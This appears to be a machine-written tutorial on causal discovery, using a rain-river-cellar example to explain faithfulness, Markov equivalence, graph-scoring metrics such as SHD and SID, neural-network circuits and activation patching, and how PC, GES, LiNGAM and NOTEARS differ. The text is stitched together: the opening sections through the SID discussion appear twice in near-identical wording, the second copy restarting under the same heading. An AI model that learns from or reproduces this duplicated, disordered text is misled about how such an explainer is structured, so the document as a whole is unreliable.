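# Testing causal-discovery methods on simulated data with known structure, and whether the results carry over to neural networks

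## Causal graphs, circuits and how a recovered graph is scored

Causal discovery tries to infer a graph of causes and effects among variables from data about them. The review *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) gives examples from biology (which proteins in a cell regulate which), psychology (how symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression affect one another) and finance. In each case, a researcher gives a program a table of measurements, and the program returns a diagram of arrows between the variables.

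It is hard to check whether a recovered graph is right, because the true graph is usually unknown and different methods often return different graphs from the same data. Researchers therefore mostly test their methods on data simulated from a graph they chose, and measure how far the returned graph is from the chosen one. The results depend heavily on how the data are simulated and how that distance is measured.

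People who study artificial neural networks have a similar problem. They want to recover the mechanism behind some part of a network's behaviour, but although they can read every connection and intervene on any part of the network, they don't know which parts do what. Whether a method's success on simulated data predicts success on neural networks depends on how much the two tasks have in common.

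### A chain of three variables

Let X be a day's rainfall in a valley, Y the level of the river, and Z the depth of water in a riverside cellar. Rain raises the river and the river floods the cellar, so the graph is X→Y→Z. This is a directed acyclic graph (DAG) because its arrows run one way and no path along them leads back to its start. Each arrow points from a direct cause, called a "parent", to its effect, so X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z.

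A structural causal model (SCM) is a DAG plus an equation that produces each variable from its parents and a noise term. In the simplest case the equations are linear:

X = ε_X,  Y = bX + ε_Y,  Z = cY + ε_Z

The noise terms ε are independent of one another and represent everything else that affects each variable. If b is 2 and c is 3, one more unit of rain raises the river by two units and the cellar water by six.

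An intervention replaces one of these equations. Suppose an engineer uses a sluice to hold the river at level y whatever the weather. The second equation becomes Y = y, and X no longer affects Y. Working the sluice affects the cellar but not the rain. The usual notation is do(Y = y), which distinguishes setting the river to y from seeing it at y. Only seeing it there is strong evidence that it rained. Observational data come from watching the valley, and interventional data come from recording it while someone works the sluice.

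In the observational data, rain and cellar water are associated. The association disappears if we condition on the river level by looking only at days when it was the same, because rain reaches the cellar only through the river. X and Z are then conditionally independent given Y. The general rule for reading such independences off a DAG is called d-separation. Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a path blocks the path, unless two arrows meet head to head at that variable. The path X→Y←Z is blocked at first, and conditioning on Y opens it. For example, two unrelated causes of a flood become related once we know that the flood happened, since ruling one out makes the other more likely.

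Many methods reason in the opposite direction, from independences in the data to the graph, which requires assumptions. One is that the distribution is faithful, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the graph and none from cancellation or redundancy. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) works through a case where faithfulness fails, and the same failure can arise in the valley example. If the cellar has a pump that runs harder the more it rains, the graph gains a direct arrow X→Z. If the pump's strength happens to be exactly bc, the third equation becomes Z = cY − bcX + ε_Z. Substituting for Y cancels the rain terms and leaves Z = cε_Y + ε_Z. Rain then affects the cellar by two routes, but the data show no connection between them. Such an exact match is unlikely, but Ni points out that excluding exact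 cancellation is not enough with a finite sample, in which a weak dependence can look the same as independence.

Another assumption is causal sufficiency, which means that every common cause of the recorded variables is also recorded. Suppose snowmelt in the hills raises both the river and the groundwater that seeps into the cellar. Part of the association between Y and Z then comes from snowmelt. If nobody measured the snow, a method that assumes sufficiency will attribute the whole association to causation among the recorded variables.

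Even if both assumptions hold and data are unlimited, independence tests cannot identify the valley's graph. The fork X←Y→Z and the reversed chain X←Y←Z imply the same single independence as the true chain X→Y→Z, that of X and Z given Y. The three graphs form a Markov equivalence class, the set of all DAGs that imply the same conditional independences. (The head-to-head graph X→Y←Z implies a different independence and is in a class by itself.) Ni shows that, with Gaussian noise, the same observational distribution fits all three graphs, but the true chain implies that rain has an effect of size bc on the cellar, while the other two imply no effect. In our example, bc is six units of water per unit of rain.

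Some methods choose among these graphs by making further assumptions about the noise. Others return the whole class, here X—Y—Z with no arrowheads. An experiment can identify the graph more directly, and here one intervention on Y does this. If we operate the sluice, only the cellar responds under the true chain, both the rain and the cellar respond under the fork, and only the rain responds under the reversed chain. For larger graphs, *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (Brouillard, Squires and colleagues, 2024) states that intervening separately on every variable except one is enough to identify the graph, and that fewer interventions usually suffice.

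### Counting wrong arrows

Suppose a method has looked at the valley and returned the fork X←Y→Z. How wrong is it?

The most common score is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of edges to add, delete or reverse to turn the recovered graph into the true one. Here one reversal is enough, so the SHD is 1. *Mapping and Advancing the Scalability-Accuracy Frontier of Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (2026) also counts a reversed edge as one error, but it could count as two, a missing arrow and a spurious one. *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026), an introduction to causal discovery for time series, points out this ambiguity. It is hard to compare SHDs from different papers without knowing which convention each one used.

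Precision and recall measure different kinds of error. Precision is the share of the returned arrows that are true, and recall is the share of the true arrows that the method returned. The returned fork has two arrows. Y→Z is right and Y→X is wrong, so precision is 1/2. Recall is also 1/2, because the method found one of the two true arrows. Papers often report the harmonic mean of precision and recall, called the F1 score, which is 1/2 here too. If we ignore the arrowheads and compare only the "skeleton", meaning which pairs are joined, precision and recall both rise to 1. Skeleton scores therefore leave out the direction of the arrows, which is the hard part of this example.

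Many methods, especially those built on neural networks, give every possible arrow a score instead of returning a finished graph, so someone has to choose the cut-off above which an arrow counts. The area under the ROC curve measures how well the scores rank the arrows without requiring a cut-off. The curve plots the share of true arrows accepted against the share of false arrows accepted as the cut-off falls. The area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly picked true arrow outranks a randomly picked false one, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing averages 0.5. Suppose the true graph is X→Y→Z, so that two of the six possible arrows are true and four are false. If a method ranks X→Y first, then the false Y→X, then Y→Z, then the rest, X→Y outranks all four false arrows and Y→Z outranks three. Seven of the eight comparisons are correct, so the area is 7/8. *Sample, estimate,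 aggregate* (2024), which presents a neural method for causal discovery, uses a variant that computes the area edge by edge and averages over the graph.

### Counting wrong predictions

None of these scores measures how well a graph predicts the effects of interventions, which is what people usually want a causal graph for. In *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, Peters and Bühlmann (2013) proposed counting the ordered pairs of variables for which the recovered graph wrongly predicts how intervening on the first would change the second. This count, the SID, ranges from 0 to p(p − 1) for p variables.

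To get from a graph to a prediction they use a standard formula, adjustment for parents:

p(z | do(x)) = Σ p(z | x, parents of X) · p(parents of X)

To apply the formula, we compare cases in which the parents of X took the same values, then average over those values. If the graph lists Z as a parent of X, the formula doesn't apply and the prediction is that setting X doesn't change Z. A prediction counts as wrong if it would fail for at least one distribution that fits the true graph. Even with this seemingly strict criterion, the SID matched the number of wrongly computed effects every time when Peters and Bühlmann drew 20,000 pairs of random graphs and attached a linear Gaussian model to each.

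The fork X←Y→Z makes six predictions, and three are wrong, so its SID is 3. First, it makes the river (Y) a parent of rain (X), so it predicts that rain has no effect on the river. Second, it predicts that rain has no effect on the cellar (Z), because it adjusts for the river level, which blocks the only path from rain to the cellar. Third, it gives the river no parents, so the whole association between river and rain is treated as causal, and it predicts that raising the river will make it rain. It correctly predicts the effect of the river on the cellar, and that the cellar has no effect on the other two.

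Here is the same exercise for some other wrong answers to X→Y→Z, with a reversal counted as one error.

| Returned graph | SHD | Precision | Recall | SID (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X→Y→Z plus an extra X→Z | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| X→Y only, Z unconnected | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| X←Y→Z | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| X←Y←Z | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| No arrows at all | 2 | – | 0 | 3 |

The first three graphs have the same SHD, but one gives correct predictions for every intervention and another gives wrong predictions for half of them. Peters and Bühlmann give an example with a larger difference in SID. Their true graph has five variables, with arrows from X1 to X2 and from both of these to Y1, Y2 and Y3. Adding a spurious arrow Y1→Y2 gives an SHD of 1 and an SID of 0. Reversing X1→X2 also gives an SHD of 1, but eight of the twenty predictions are wrong because the reversal makes the adjustment wrong for every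 effect of X1 and of X2.

The choice of metric can also change which method looks best. In Peters and Bühlmann's simulations with 40 variables and 100 samples, the PC algorithm (which works from independence tests) had the lowest average SHD of the four methods compared, 22.6. A search that assumed equal noise variances, which was true of the simulated data, averaged 43.7. By SID the search came out ahead, with an average of 37.2 wrong predictions. PC returns an equivalence class, so its SID is a range. Even at the favourable end of that range it averaged 91.3, the worst of the four. At the unfavourable end, a more cautious variant of PC did worse still. Peters and Bühlmann interpret this to mean that PC is more reliable at finding which variables are joined than at finding which way the arrows point.

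In the second row of the table, the arrow from river to cellar is missing, yet the SID counts the graph as correct on the effect of Y on Z. This is because the SID takes only the list of variables to adjust for from the graph and the rest from the data, which still contain the association. The graph fails on the effects of Z instead, because without the arrow the adjustment does not remove that association. An empty graph does no worse than the fork for the same reason. Extra arrows do not worsen the score as long as every true arrow is present, so a graph that joins every pair of variables, with all arrows following the true causal order, gets a perfect 0. Peters and Bühlmann accept this because unnecessary adjustment reduces only statistical precision, which more data can restore, and they suggest also reporting the difference in the number of edges. *Model-oriented Graph Distances via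 Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) raises a more formal objection. The SID from one graph to another can differ from the SID in the opposite direction, and averaging the two, as Peters and Bühlmann proposed, gives a score that violates the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two graphs can be greater than the sum of their distances to a third. I don't expect this to matter much when comparing an estimate with a known truth.

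## Causal graphs, circuits and how a recovered graph is scored

Causal discovery is the attempt to infer a graph of causes and effects among variables from data about them. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026), a review of the field, gives examples from biology (which proteins in a cell regulate which), psychology (how symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression affect one another) and finance. In each case, a researcher gives a program a table of measurements, and the program returns a diagram with arrows between the variables.

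It is hard to check whether a recovered graph is right, because the true graph is usually unknown and different methods often return different graphs from the same data. Researchers therefore mostly test their methods on data simulated from a graph they chose, and measure how far the returned graph is from the chosen one. The result depends heavily on how the data are simulated and how the distance is measured.

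People who study artificial neural networks have a similar problem when they try to recover the mechanism behind some piece of a network's behaviour. They can read every connection in the network and intervene on any part of it, but they still don't know which parts do what. Whether a causal-discovery method's success on simulated data is evidence that it will work on neural networks depends on how much the two problems have in common.

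### A chain of three variables

Let X be a day's rainfall in a valley, Y the level of the river, and Z the depth of water in a riverside cellar. Rain raises the river and the river floods the cellar, so the graph is X→Y→Z. This is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), which means that each arrow points one way and no path along the arrows leads back to its start. Each arrow runs from a direct cause, called a "parent", to its effect, so X is a parent of Y, and Y is a parent of Z.

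A structural causal model (SCM) is a DAG plus an equation that produces each variable from its parents and a noise term. In the simplest case the equations are linear:

X = ε_X,  Y = bX + ε_Y,  Z = cY + ε_Z

The noise terms ε are independent of one another and stand for everything else that affects each variable. If b is 2 and c is 3, one more unit of rain raises the river by two units and the cellar water by six.

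An intervention replaces one of these equations. Suppose an engineer uses a sluice to hold the river at level y whatever the weather. The second equation becomes Y = y, so X no longer affects Y. Changing the sluice setting affects the cellar but not the rain. The usual notation is do(Y = y), which distinguishes setting the river to y from observing it at y, which would be strong evidence that it rained. Observational data come from watching the valley without intervening, and interventional data come from recording it while someone works the sluice.

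Rain and cellar water are associated in the observational data. The association disappears among days with the same river level, because rain reaches the cellar only through the river. X and Z are thus conditionally independent given Y. The general rule for reading such independences off a DAG is called d-separation. Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a path blocks the path, unless two arrows meet head to head at that variable. The path X→Y←Z is already blocked, and conditioning on Y opens it. For example, two unrelated causes of a flood become associated once we know the flood happened, because ruling one out makes the other more likely.

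Many methods reason in the opposite direction, from independences in the data to the graph, which requires assumptions. One is faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the graph rather than from cancellation or redundancy. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, work through a failure of this assumption that can also occur in the valley. If the cellar has a pump that runs harder the more it rains, the graph gains a direct arrow X→Z. If the pump's strength is exactly bc, the third equation becomes Z = cY − bcX + ε_Z. Substituting for Y gives Z = cε_Y + ε_Z, which no longer contains X. Rain affects the cellar by two routes, but the data show no dependence between rain and the cellar. An exact match would be a coincidence, but as Ni points out, excluding exact cancellation is not enough with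 a finite sample, because a weak dependence can look just like none.

Another assumption is causal sufficiency, which means that every common cause of the recorded variables has also been recorded. Suppose snowmelt in the hills raises both the river and the groundwater that seeps into the cellar. Part of the association between Y and Z then comes from snowmelt. If nobody measured it, a method that assumes sufficiency will attribute the whole association to causation among the recorded variables.

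Even with both assumptions and unlimited data, independence tests cannot identify the valley's graph. The fork X←Y→Z and the reversed chain X←Y←Z imply the same single independence as the true chain X→Y→Z. These three graphs form a Markov equivalence class, the set of all DAGs that imply the same conditional independences. (The head-to-head graph X→Y←Z implies a different independence and is the only member of its class.) The choice among the three changes the implied effect of rain on the cellar. Ni shows that, with Gaussian noise, the same observational distribution fits all three, but the true chain implies an effect of size bc while the other two imply an effect of zero. In our example, bc is six units of water per unit of rain.

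Some methods choose among these graphs by making further assumptions about the noise. Others return the class itself, here X—Y—Z with no arrowheads. An experiment can distinguish the graphs more directly. If someone operates the sluice (Y), only the cellar responds under the true chain, both the rain and the cellar respond under the fork, and only the rain responds under the reversed chain. One intervention on Y is therefore enough to identify the graph within this class. For larger graphs, *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (Brouillard, Squires and colleagues, 2024) gives the general result that intervening separately on every variable except one is enough to identify the graph, and that fewer interventions are usually sufficient.

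### Counting wrong arrows

Suppose a method has looked at the valley and returned the fork X←Y→Z. How wrong is it?

The most common score is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of edges to add, delete or reverse to turn the recovered graph into the true one. Here one reversal is enough, so the SHD is 1. *Mapping and Advancing the Scalability-Accuracy Frontier of Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (2026) counts a reversed edge as one error, but it could also be counted as two, a missing arrow and a spurious one. *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026), an introduction to causal discovery for time series, notes this ambiguity. SHDs from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless each paper states its convention.

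Precision is the share of the returned arrows that are true, and recall is the share of the true arrows that the method returned. The fork has two arrows, of which Y→Z is right and Y→X is wrong, so precision is 1/2. The fork contains one of the two true arrows, so recall is also 1/2. Papers often report the harmonic mean of the two, called the F1 score, which is 1/2 here as well. If we ignore the arrowheads and compare only the "skeleton", meaning which pairs are joined, precision and recall both rise to 1. A paper that reports only skeleton scores would therefore leave out the hard part of this example, which is finding the arrows' directions.

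Many methods return a number for every possible arrow instead of a finished graph, and someone has to pick the cut-off above which an arrow counts. The area under the ROC curve avoids that choice. The curve plots the share of true arrows accepted against the share of false arrows accepted as the cut-off falls. The area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly picked true arrow outranks a randomly picked false one, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Three variables allow six possible arrows, and in the valley two are true and four are false. If a method ranks X→Y first, then the false Y→X, then Y→Z, then the rest, X→Y outranks all four false arrows and Y→Z outranks three of them. Seven of the eight comparisons are right, so the area is 7/8. *Sample, estimate, aggregate* (2024), which presents a neural method for causal discovery, uses a variant that computes the area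 edge by edge and averages over the graph.

### Counting wrong predictions

People usually want a causal graph so they can predict the effects of interventions, but none of these scores measures how well a recovered graph serves that purpose. Peters and Bühlmann (2013) proposed one that does in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*. The SID is the number of ordered pairs of variables for which the recovered graph leads to a wrong prediction of how intervening on the first variable would change the second. With p variables, it ranges from 0 to p(p − 1).

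To get from a graph to a prediction they use a standard formula, adjustment for parents:

p(z | do(x)) = Σ p(z | x, parents of X) · p(parents of X)

In this formula, we compare cases in which the parents of X took the same values, then average over those values. If the graph lists Z as a parent of X, the formula doesn't apply and the prediction is that setting X does not change Z. A prediction counts as wrong if it would fail for at least one distribution that fits the true graph. This strict criterion did not inflate the error count when Peters and Bühlmann tested it on random graphs. They drew 20,000 pairs of graphs and attached a linear Gaussian model to each, and the SID matched the number of wrongly computed effects every time.

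The fork X←Y→Z gets three of the six predictions wrong, so its SID is 3. It makes the river (Y) a parent of rain (X), so it wrongly predicts that rain has no effect on the river. Its prediction for the effect of rain on the cellar (Z) adjusts for the river level, which blocks the only path from rain to the cellar, so it wrongly predicts no effect there too. Because the river has no parents in the fork, the third wrong prediction treats the whole association between river and rain as an effect of the river on rain. The fork correctly predicts the effect of the river on the cellar and the absence of any effect of the cellar on the other two.

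Here is the same exercise for some other wrong answers to X→Y→Z, counting a reversal as one error.

| Returned graph | SHD | Precision | Recall | SID (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X→Y→Z plus an extra X→Z | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| X→Y only, Z unconnected | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| X←Y→Z | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| X←Y←Z | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| No arrows at all | 2 | – | 0 | 3 |

Three of these graphs have an SHD of 1, but the one with the extra arrow predicts every intervention correctly, while the fork gets half of them wrong. Peters and Bühlmann give an example with a wider gap. Their true graph has five variables, with arrows from X1 to X2 and from both of these to Y1, Y2 and Y3. Adding a spurious arrow Y1→Y2 gives an SHD of 1 and an SID of 0. Reversing X1→X2 also gives an SHD of 1, but eight of the twenty predictions are wrong because the reversed graph gives the wrong adjustment set for every effect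 of X1 and of X2.

The choice of score can also change which method looks best. In Peters and Bühlmann's simulations with 40 variables and 100 samples, the PC algorithm (which works from independence tests) had the lowest average SHD of the four methods compared, 22.6. A search that correctly assumed equal noise variances scored 43.7. By SID the search did best, with an average of 37.2 wrong predictions. PC returns an equivalence class, so its SID is a range, and even the favourable end of that range averaged 91.3, the worst of the four. At the unfavourable end, a more cautious variant of PC did worse. They take this to mean that PC identifies which variables are joined more reliably than which way the arrows point.

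The SID takes from a graph only the list of variables to adjust for and leaves the rest to the data. The graph in the table that lacks the arrow from river to cellar therefore passes on the effect of Y on Z, because the data still contain the association. It fails on the effects of Z, because without the arrow nothing explains that association away. Extra arrows do not worsen the score as long as every true arrow is present. A graph that joins every pair, with all arrows following the true causal order, gets a perfect 0. Peters and Bühlmann accept this because they consider superfluous adjustment only a statistical problem, which more data can ease, and they suggest also reporting the difference in the number of edges. *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) raises a more formal objection. The SID from one graph to another can differ from the SID in the opposite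 direction, and if the two are averaged, the distance between two graphs can be greater than the sum of their distances to a third. This is a real defect in a distance between arbitrary graphs, but probably a minor one when comparing an estimate with a known truth.

Every score so far can penalize a method for failing to distinguish graphs that imply the same independences. The fork and the reversed chain are Markov equivalent to the true graph, so a method that relies only on independences in observational data could return either one, even if it used the data perfectly. The fork would get an SHD of 1 and an SID of 3, and the reversed chain an SHD of 2 and an SID of 6. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) calls such results distorted and modifies SHD and F1 to account for the equivalence class. Peters and Bühlmann instead report the lowest and highest SID among the graphs in the class. For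 a chain of p variables, these are 0 and p(p − 1), the widest possible range.

Most researchers score a recovered graph only by comparing it with the true graph. Brouillard and colleagues reviewed 167 papers from machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2024. Every study with simulated data used a structural score of this kind, and 86% used nothing else. Only 9.1% tested whether the learned model could predict data from an intervention not used in training, which the reviewers consider closest to what practitioners care about.

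### Graphs inside a neural network

A neural network is a long composition of simple calculations. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, text enters as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token becomes a vector of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network mechanisms, describes a typical layer as having two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Each component reads from a running total and adds its output to it. An activation is the value of part of the network on a given input.

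A network's computation graph has a node for every component and an arrow wherever one component's output feeds into another. Within a single pass the calculation only runs forward, so the graph is a DAG. If we attach to each node the formula that its component computes, the graph has the form of an SCM without the noise. All the variation comes from the input, which exactly determines the value of every later node.

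The missing noise can hide arrows when the graph is recovered from recorded activations. Suppose that, in the valley example, the river level Y is exactly 2X, where X is the rain. Once X is known, Y adds nothing to a prediction of the cellar Z, so Y and Z are independent given X in the data despite the arrow between them. This redundancy violates faithfulness. Like the river level, every component inside a network is completely determined by its parents.

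But nobody needs to recover the wiring of a network that way, because the engineers who built it already know every connection. They don't know which part of the network does a given job.

Such a part is usually called a circuit, the subgraph of a network's components and connections that carries out a given task. Barez and colleagues give the example of continuing a sequence such as A B C A B with C. In a small network with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, the circuit for this task consists of two kinds of head and the connection between them. A head in the first layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of C holds information about the B before it. At the final B, a head in the second layer attends to the position that holds information about an earlier B, which is the position of C, and promotes C as the next token.

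What the nodes should be is partly the researcher's choice. Single neurons make poor variables, because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. One half, the encoder, turns an activation vector h into a much longer vector z, and the other half, the decoder D, rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

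‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second pushes most entries of z to zero, with λ setting the balance between them. Researchers can then draw circuits whose nodes are features. Because the reconstruction is approximate, such a circuit describes an approximation to the network.

To find out whether a component matters, researchers intervene on it. Activation patching means replacing an activation with its value from another input and measuring the change in output. If M is some measure of the output, say how strongly the network prefers C to other tokens, the effect of a component S on input x is

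M(output on x) − M(output on x, with S replaced)

This is the intervention do(S = s), with s taken from a second run of the network. In the example, the second input could be A D C A B, which has no earlier B followed by C. If the account of the two heads is right, patching the first-layer head's activation from that run into the original one should make the network less likely to predict C. Some researchers patch in zero or an average activation instead. A finer version, path patching, replaces the component's output along only one connection.

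Patching can also test a whole circuit, by patching everything outside it and measuring how much of the network's behaviour remains. Circuit faithfulness is how well the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour of the whole network. Despite the shared name, it is unrelated to the faithfulness of a distribution. A circuit can have high circuit faithfulness even if the network's activations violate distributional faithfulness at every node.

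Scoring a recovered circuit is in one way easier than scoring a graph of the valley. The network's wiring fixes the candidate edges and their directions, so a method cannot reverse an edge, and the SHD is the number of missing edges plus the number of extra ones. Precision, recall and the area under the ROC curve are calculated as before. All of these scores require a known true circuit, which the wiring diagram doesn't provide. Researchers have to either build a network around a known circuit or establish by experiment which circuit a trained network uses. Circuit faithfulness can be measured without knowing the true circuit, but it only measures whether a subgraph is enough to reproduce the behaviour, and in a network with redundant pathways more than one subgraph may be enough.

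## Why causal-discovery methods return different graphs from the same data

The valley example is small enough to work through by hand with four well-known methods, PC, GES, LiNGAM and NOTEARS. Let both coefficients be 1 and let all three noise terms be Gaussian with variance 1:

X = ε_X,  Y = X + ε_Y,  Z = Y + ε_Z

Rain (X), river (Y) and cellar (Z) then have variances 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is 0.71 between X and Y, 0.82 between Y and Z, and 0.58 between X and Z. Even with unlimited data, and so no sampling error, PC and GES return a graph without arrowheads, NOTEARS returns the true chain, and LiNGAM has no basis for choosing any direction. All four methods assume that the graph is a DAG and that no common cause is hidden, so these assumptions can't explain the differences.

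### PC: deleting edges by independence tests

The PC algorithm (1991) is named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. As Averin and colleagues describe, it starts with an edge between every pair of variables and deletes edges in rounds. In the first round it tests whether each pair is independent. In the second it retests the remaining pairs while conditioning on one neighbour, in the third on two, and so on. If a pair tests as independent, PC deletes the edge and records the variables it conditioned on as the pair's "separating set".

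The first round deletes no edges in the valley, because all three correlations are well above zero. The second round uses partial correlations, which measure the correlation that remains after removing the linear effect of other variables. The partial correlation is 0.5 for X and Y given Z, 0.71 for Y and Z given X, and 0 for X and Z given Y. PC therefore deletes the edge between X and Z and records Y as the separating set.

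To orient the edges, PC then checks each pair of unjoined variables that share a neighbour to see whether that neighbour is in their separating set. If it isn't, both edges must point into the neighbour, since conditioning on it wasn't needed to make the pair independent. Here Y is in the separating set of X and Z, so the arrows don't meet at Y. Further rules orient an edge when the opposite direction would create a cycle or a new head-to-head meeting, but they need at least one existing arrowhead. There are none here, so PC returns X–Y–Z with both edges undirected.

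PC provably returns the correct equivalence class if the distribution is faithful, there are no hidden common causes, and every conditional-independence test result is correct. This guarantee doesn't require linear equations or Gaussian noise, but the chosen test may. For example, a zero partial correlation implies conditional independence only under restrictive assumptions such as joint Gaussianity.

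### GES: scoring whole graphs

Greedy equivalence search (GES) gives each graph a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. With Gaussian noise, n samples and a common choice of penalty, the score is, up to a constant,

−(n/2) Σ log(residual variance of each variable given its parents) − (log n / 2) · (number of edges)

In the true chain X→Y→Z, the residual variances of X, Y and Z are all 1. In the fork X←Y→Z, they are ½, 2 and 1, because Y has no parents and keeps its full variance of 2. In the reversed chain X←Y←Z, they are ½, ⅔ and 3. The sum of their logarithms is the logarithm of their product, which is 1 for all three graphs. The graphs also have the same number of edges, so their scores are equal, as they are for any Markov-equivalent graphs under this Gaussian score.

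GES therefore searches over equivalence classes. It starts with no edges, where the product of the variances is 6. Adding Y–Z lowers the product to 2, more than any other edge would, and adding X–Y then lowers it to 1. A third edge would leave the product at 1 and increase the penalty, so GES stops adding edges. In a second phase it tries deleting edges, but each deletion would worsen the score. It returns X–Y–Z, as PC did.

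Most greedy searches can get stuck at a graph that no single change improves. David Chickering proved in 2002 that, given a suitable score and a faithful distribution, GES avoids this problem as the sample grows and reaches the true equivalence class.

### LiNGAM: direction from the shape of the noise

The linear non-Gaussian acyclic model (LiNGAM, 2006) uses information that correlations leave out. Suppose rain is X = ε_X and river level is Y = X + ε_Y, where the two noise terms are independent and have equal variance. Regressing Y on X leaves the residual ε_Y, which is independent of X. Regressing X on Y gives a slope of ½ and leaves the residual (ε_X − ε_Y)/2. Least squares makes this residual uncorrelated with Y, even though both contain the same two noise terms. If the noise is Gaussian, uncorrelated also means independent, so the wrong direction fits as well as the right one. With non-Gaussian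 noise, the residual and Y are dependent, and LiNGAM uses that dependence to rule out the wrong direction.

Suppose instead that each noise term is uniform between −1 and 1. When Y is 2, both noise terms must be 1, and the residual from the backward regression of X on Y is 0. When Y is 0, the noise terms are equal and opposite, and the residual can be anything from −1 to 1. The residual's spread therefore depends on Y, so X←Y cannot be a linear model with independent noise. Ni derives the general result from the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. By this theorem, if two linear combinations of independent noise terms are independent, any noise term that appears in both must be Gaussian.

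The original algorithm applies this idea to all variables at once. In matrix form, the model is x = Bx + ε, where B holds the coefficients, so x = (I − B)⁻¹ε. The data are mixtures of independent noise terms. Independent component analysis, a technique for unmixing non-Gaussian signals, recovers the mixing matrix except for the order and scale of the signals. Both can then be determined because the graph has no cycles. A later version, DirectLiNGAM, looks for a variable that is independent of the residuals left after regressing the others on it. It puts that variable first in the causal order, removes its effect from the rest and repeats.

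If the equations are linear and the noise terms are independent and non-Gaussian, LiNGAM's theorem guarantees that the whole DAG and its coefficients can be recovered. The theorem doesn't require faithfulness, so in principle LiNGAM would work even for the exactly cancelling cellar pump. But the guarantee doesn't apply to the valley with Gaussian noise. A program would still return a DAG, because LiNGAM always outputs one, but chance irregularities in the sample would determine the arrows.

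### NOTEARS: least squares without cycles

The number of possible DAGs grows extremely fast, from 25 with three variables to 29,281 with five. NOTEARS (2018) avoids searching through them by optimising a matrix W of edge weights. If T is the data table, with n rows and a column for each of the d variables, NOTEARS minimises

(1/2n)‖T − TW‖² + λ‖W‖₁  subject to  tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0

The first term is the squared error from predicting each variable from its parents. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the absolute weights and pushes small ones to zero. The constraint rules out cycles. W∘W squares every weight, so positive and negative weights can't cancel. The diagonal of its m-th power gives the total weight of all round trips of m steps, and the matrix exponential adds up all the powers after dividing the m-th by m!. The trace is therefore d if there are no round trips and larger otherwise.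 If X→Y and Y→X both have weight 1, the left-hand side is about 1.09, and deleting either arrow reduces it to 0. The expression is smooth, so ordinary gradient methods can handle it.

DAGMA (2022) keeps the same approach but replaces the constraint with −log det(sI − W∘W) + d log s = 0, where s must exceed the largest absolute eigenvalue of W∘W. It also adds up round trips, but divides those of m steps by m·sᵐ. For a cycle of ten arrows, the divisor is about 3.6 million in NOTEARS and 10 in DAGMA with s = 1, so long cycles influence the NOTEARS constraint much less than DAGMA's.

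For the valley, the expected squared error is proportional to the sum of the residual variances:

- True chain X→Y→Z: 1 + 1 + 1 = 3
- Fork X←Y→Z: ½ + 2 + 1 = 3.5
- Reversed chain X←Y←Z: ½ + ⅔ + 3 ≈ 4.17

NOTEARS thus selects the true chain, whereas GES scores all three graphs equally. The residual variances have the same product in all three graphs, so their sum is smallest in the graph where they are equal. That graph is the true chain, because its three noise variances are equal. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.1, the best solution is still the true chain, but its weights shrink from 1 to 0.9 and 0.95.

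The choice of direction therefore depends entirely on the assumption of equal noise variances. Suppose rain is recorded in a unit half the size, so that ε_X has variance 4 and the effect of rain on the river is ½, with everything else as before. The true chain now scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the fork scores 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so NOTEARS reverses the first arrow. The fork's residual variances are unequal, so inspecting them could reveal that the assumption had failed, but the least-squares score does not check for this.

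*Nonnegative DAG Learning via Concomitant Estimation* (Navarro, Mateos and Rey, 2026) points out that least-squares scores make this assumption implicitly, and that methods of this kind are not guaranteed to find the global optimum. So even where a theorem shows that the best-scoring graph is the true one, the program may return a different graph. That graph may also contain a cycle, because the program enforces the acyclicity constraint only to a numerical tolerance and then uses a cut-off to remove small weights.

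### Different targets and different assumptions

The table below gives the results with unlimited data for the original valley, the same valley with uniform noise of equal variance, and the Gaussian valley with unequal noise variances.

| Method | Source of directions | Gaussian, equal variances | Uniform, equal variances | Gaussian, unequal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | Independences | X–Y–Z | X–Y–Z | X–Y–Z |
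| GES | Gaussian likelihood | X–Y–Z | X–Y–Z | X–Y–Z |
| LiNGAM | Non-Gaussian noise | No basis | X→Y→Z | No basis |
| NOTEARS | Equal noise variances | X→Y→Z | X→Y→Z | X←Y→Z |

Some of these outputs differ but are compatible. PC is meant to return an equivalence class and NOTEARS a DAG, and in the original valley the NOTEARS graph belongs to the class that PC returned. Ni recommends comparing each method with the target it can identify. If we convert every DAG in the table to its equivalence class, even the wrong fork becomes X–Y–Z, and the methods agree wherever they return an answer.

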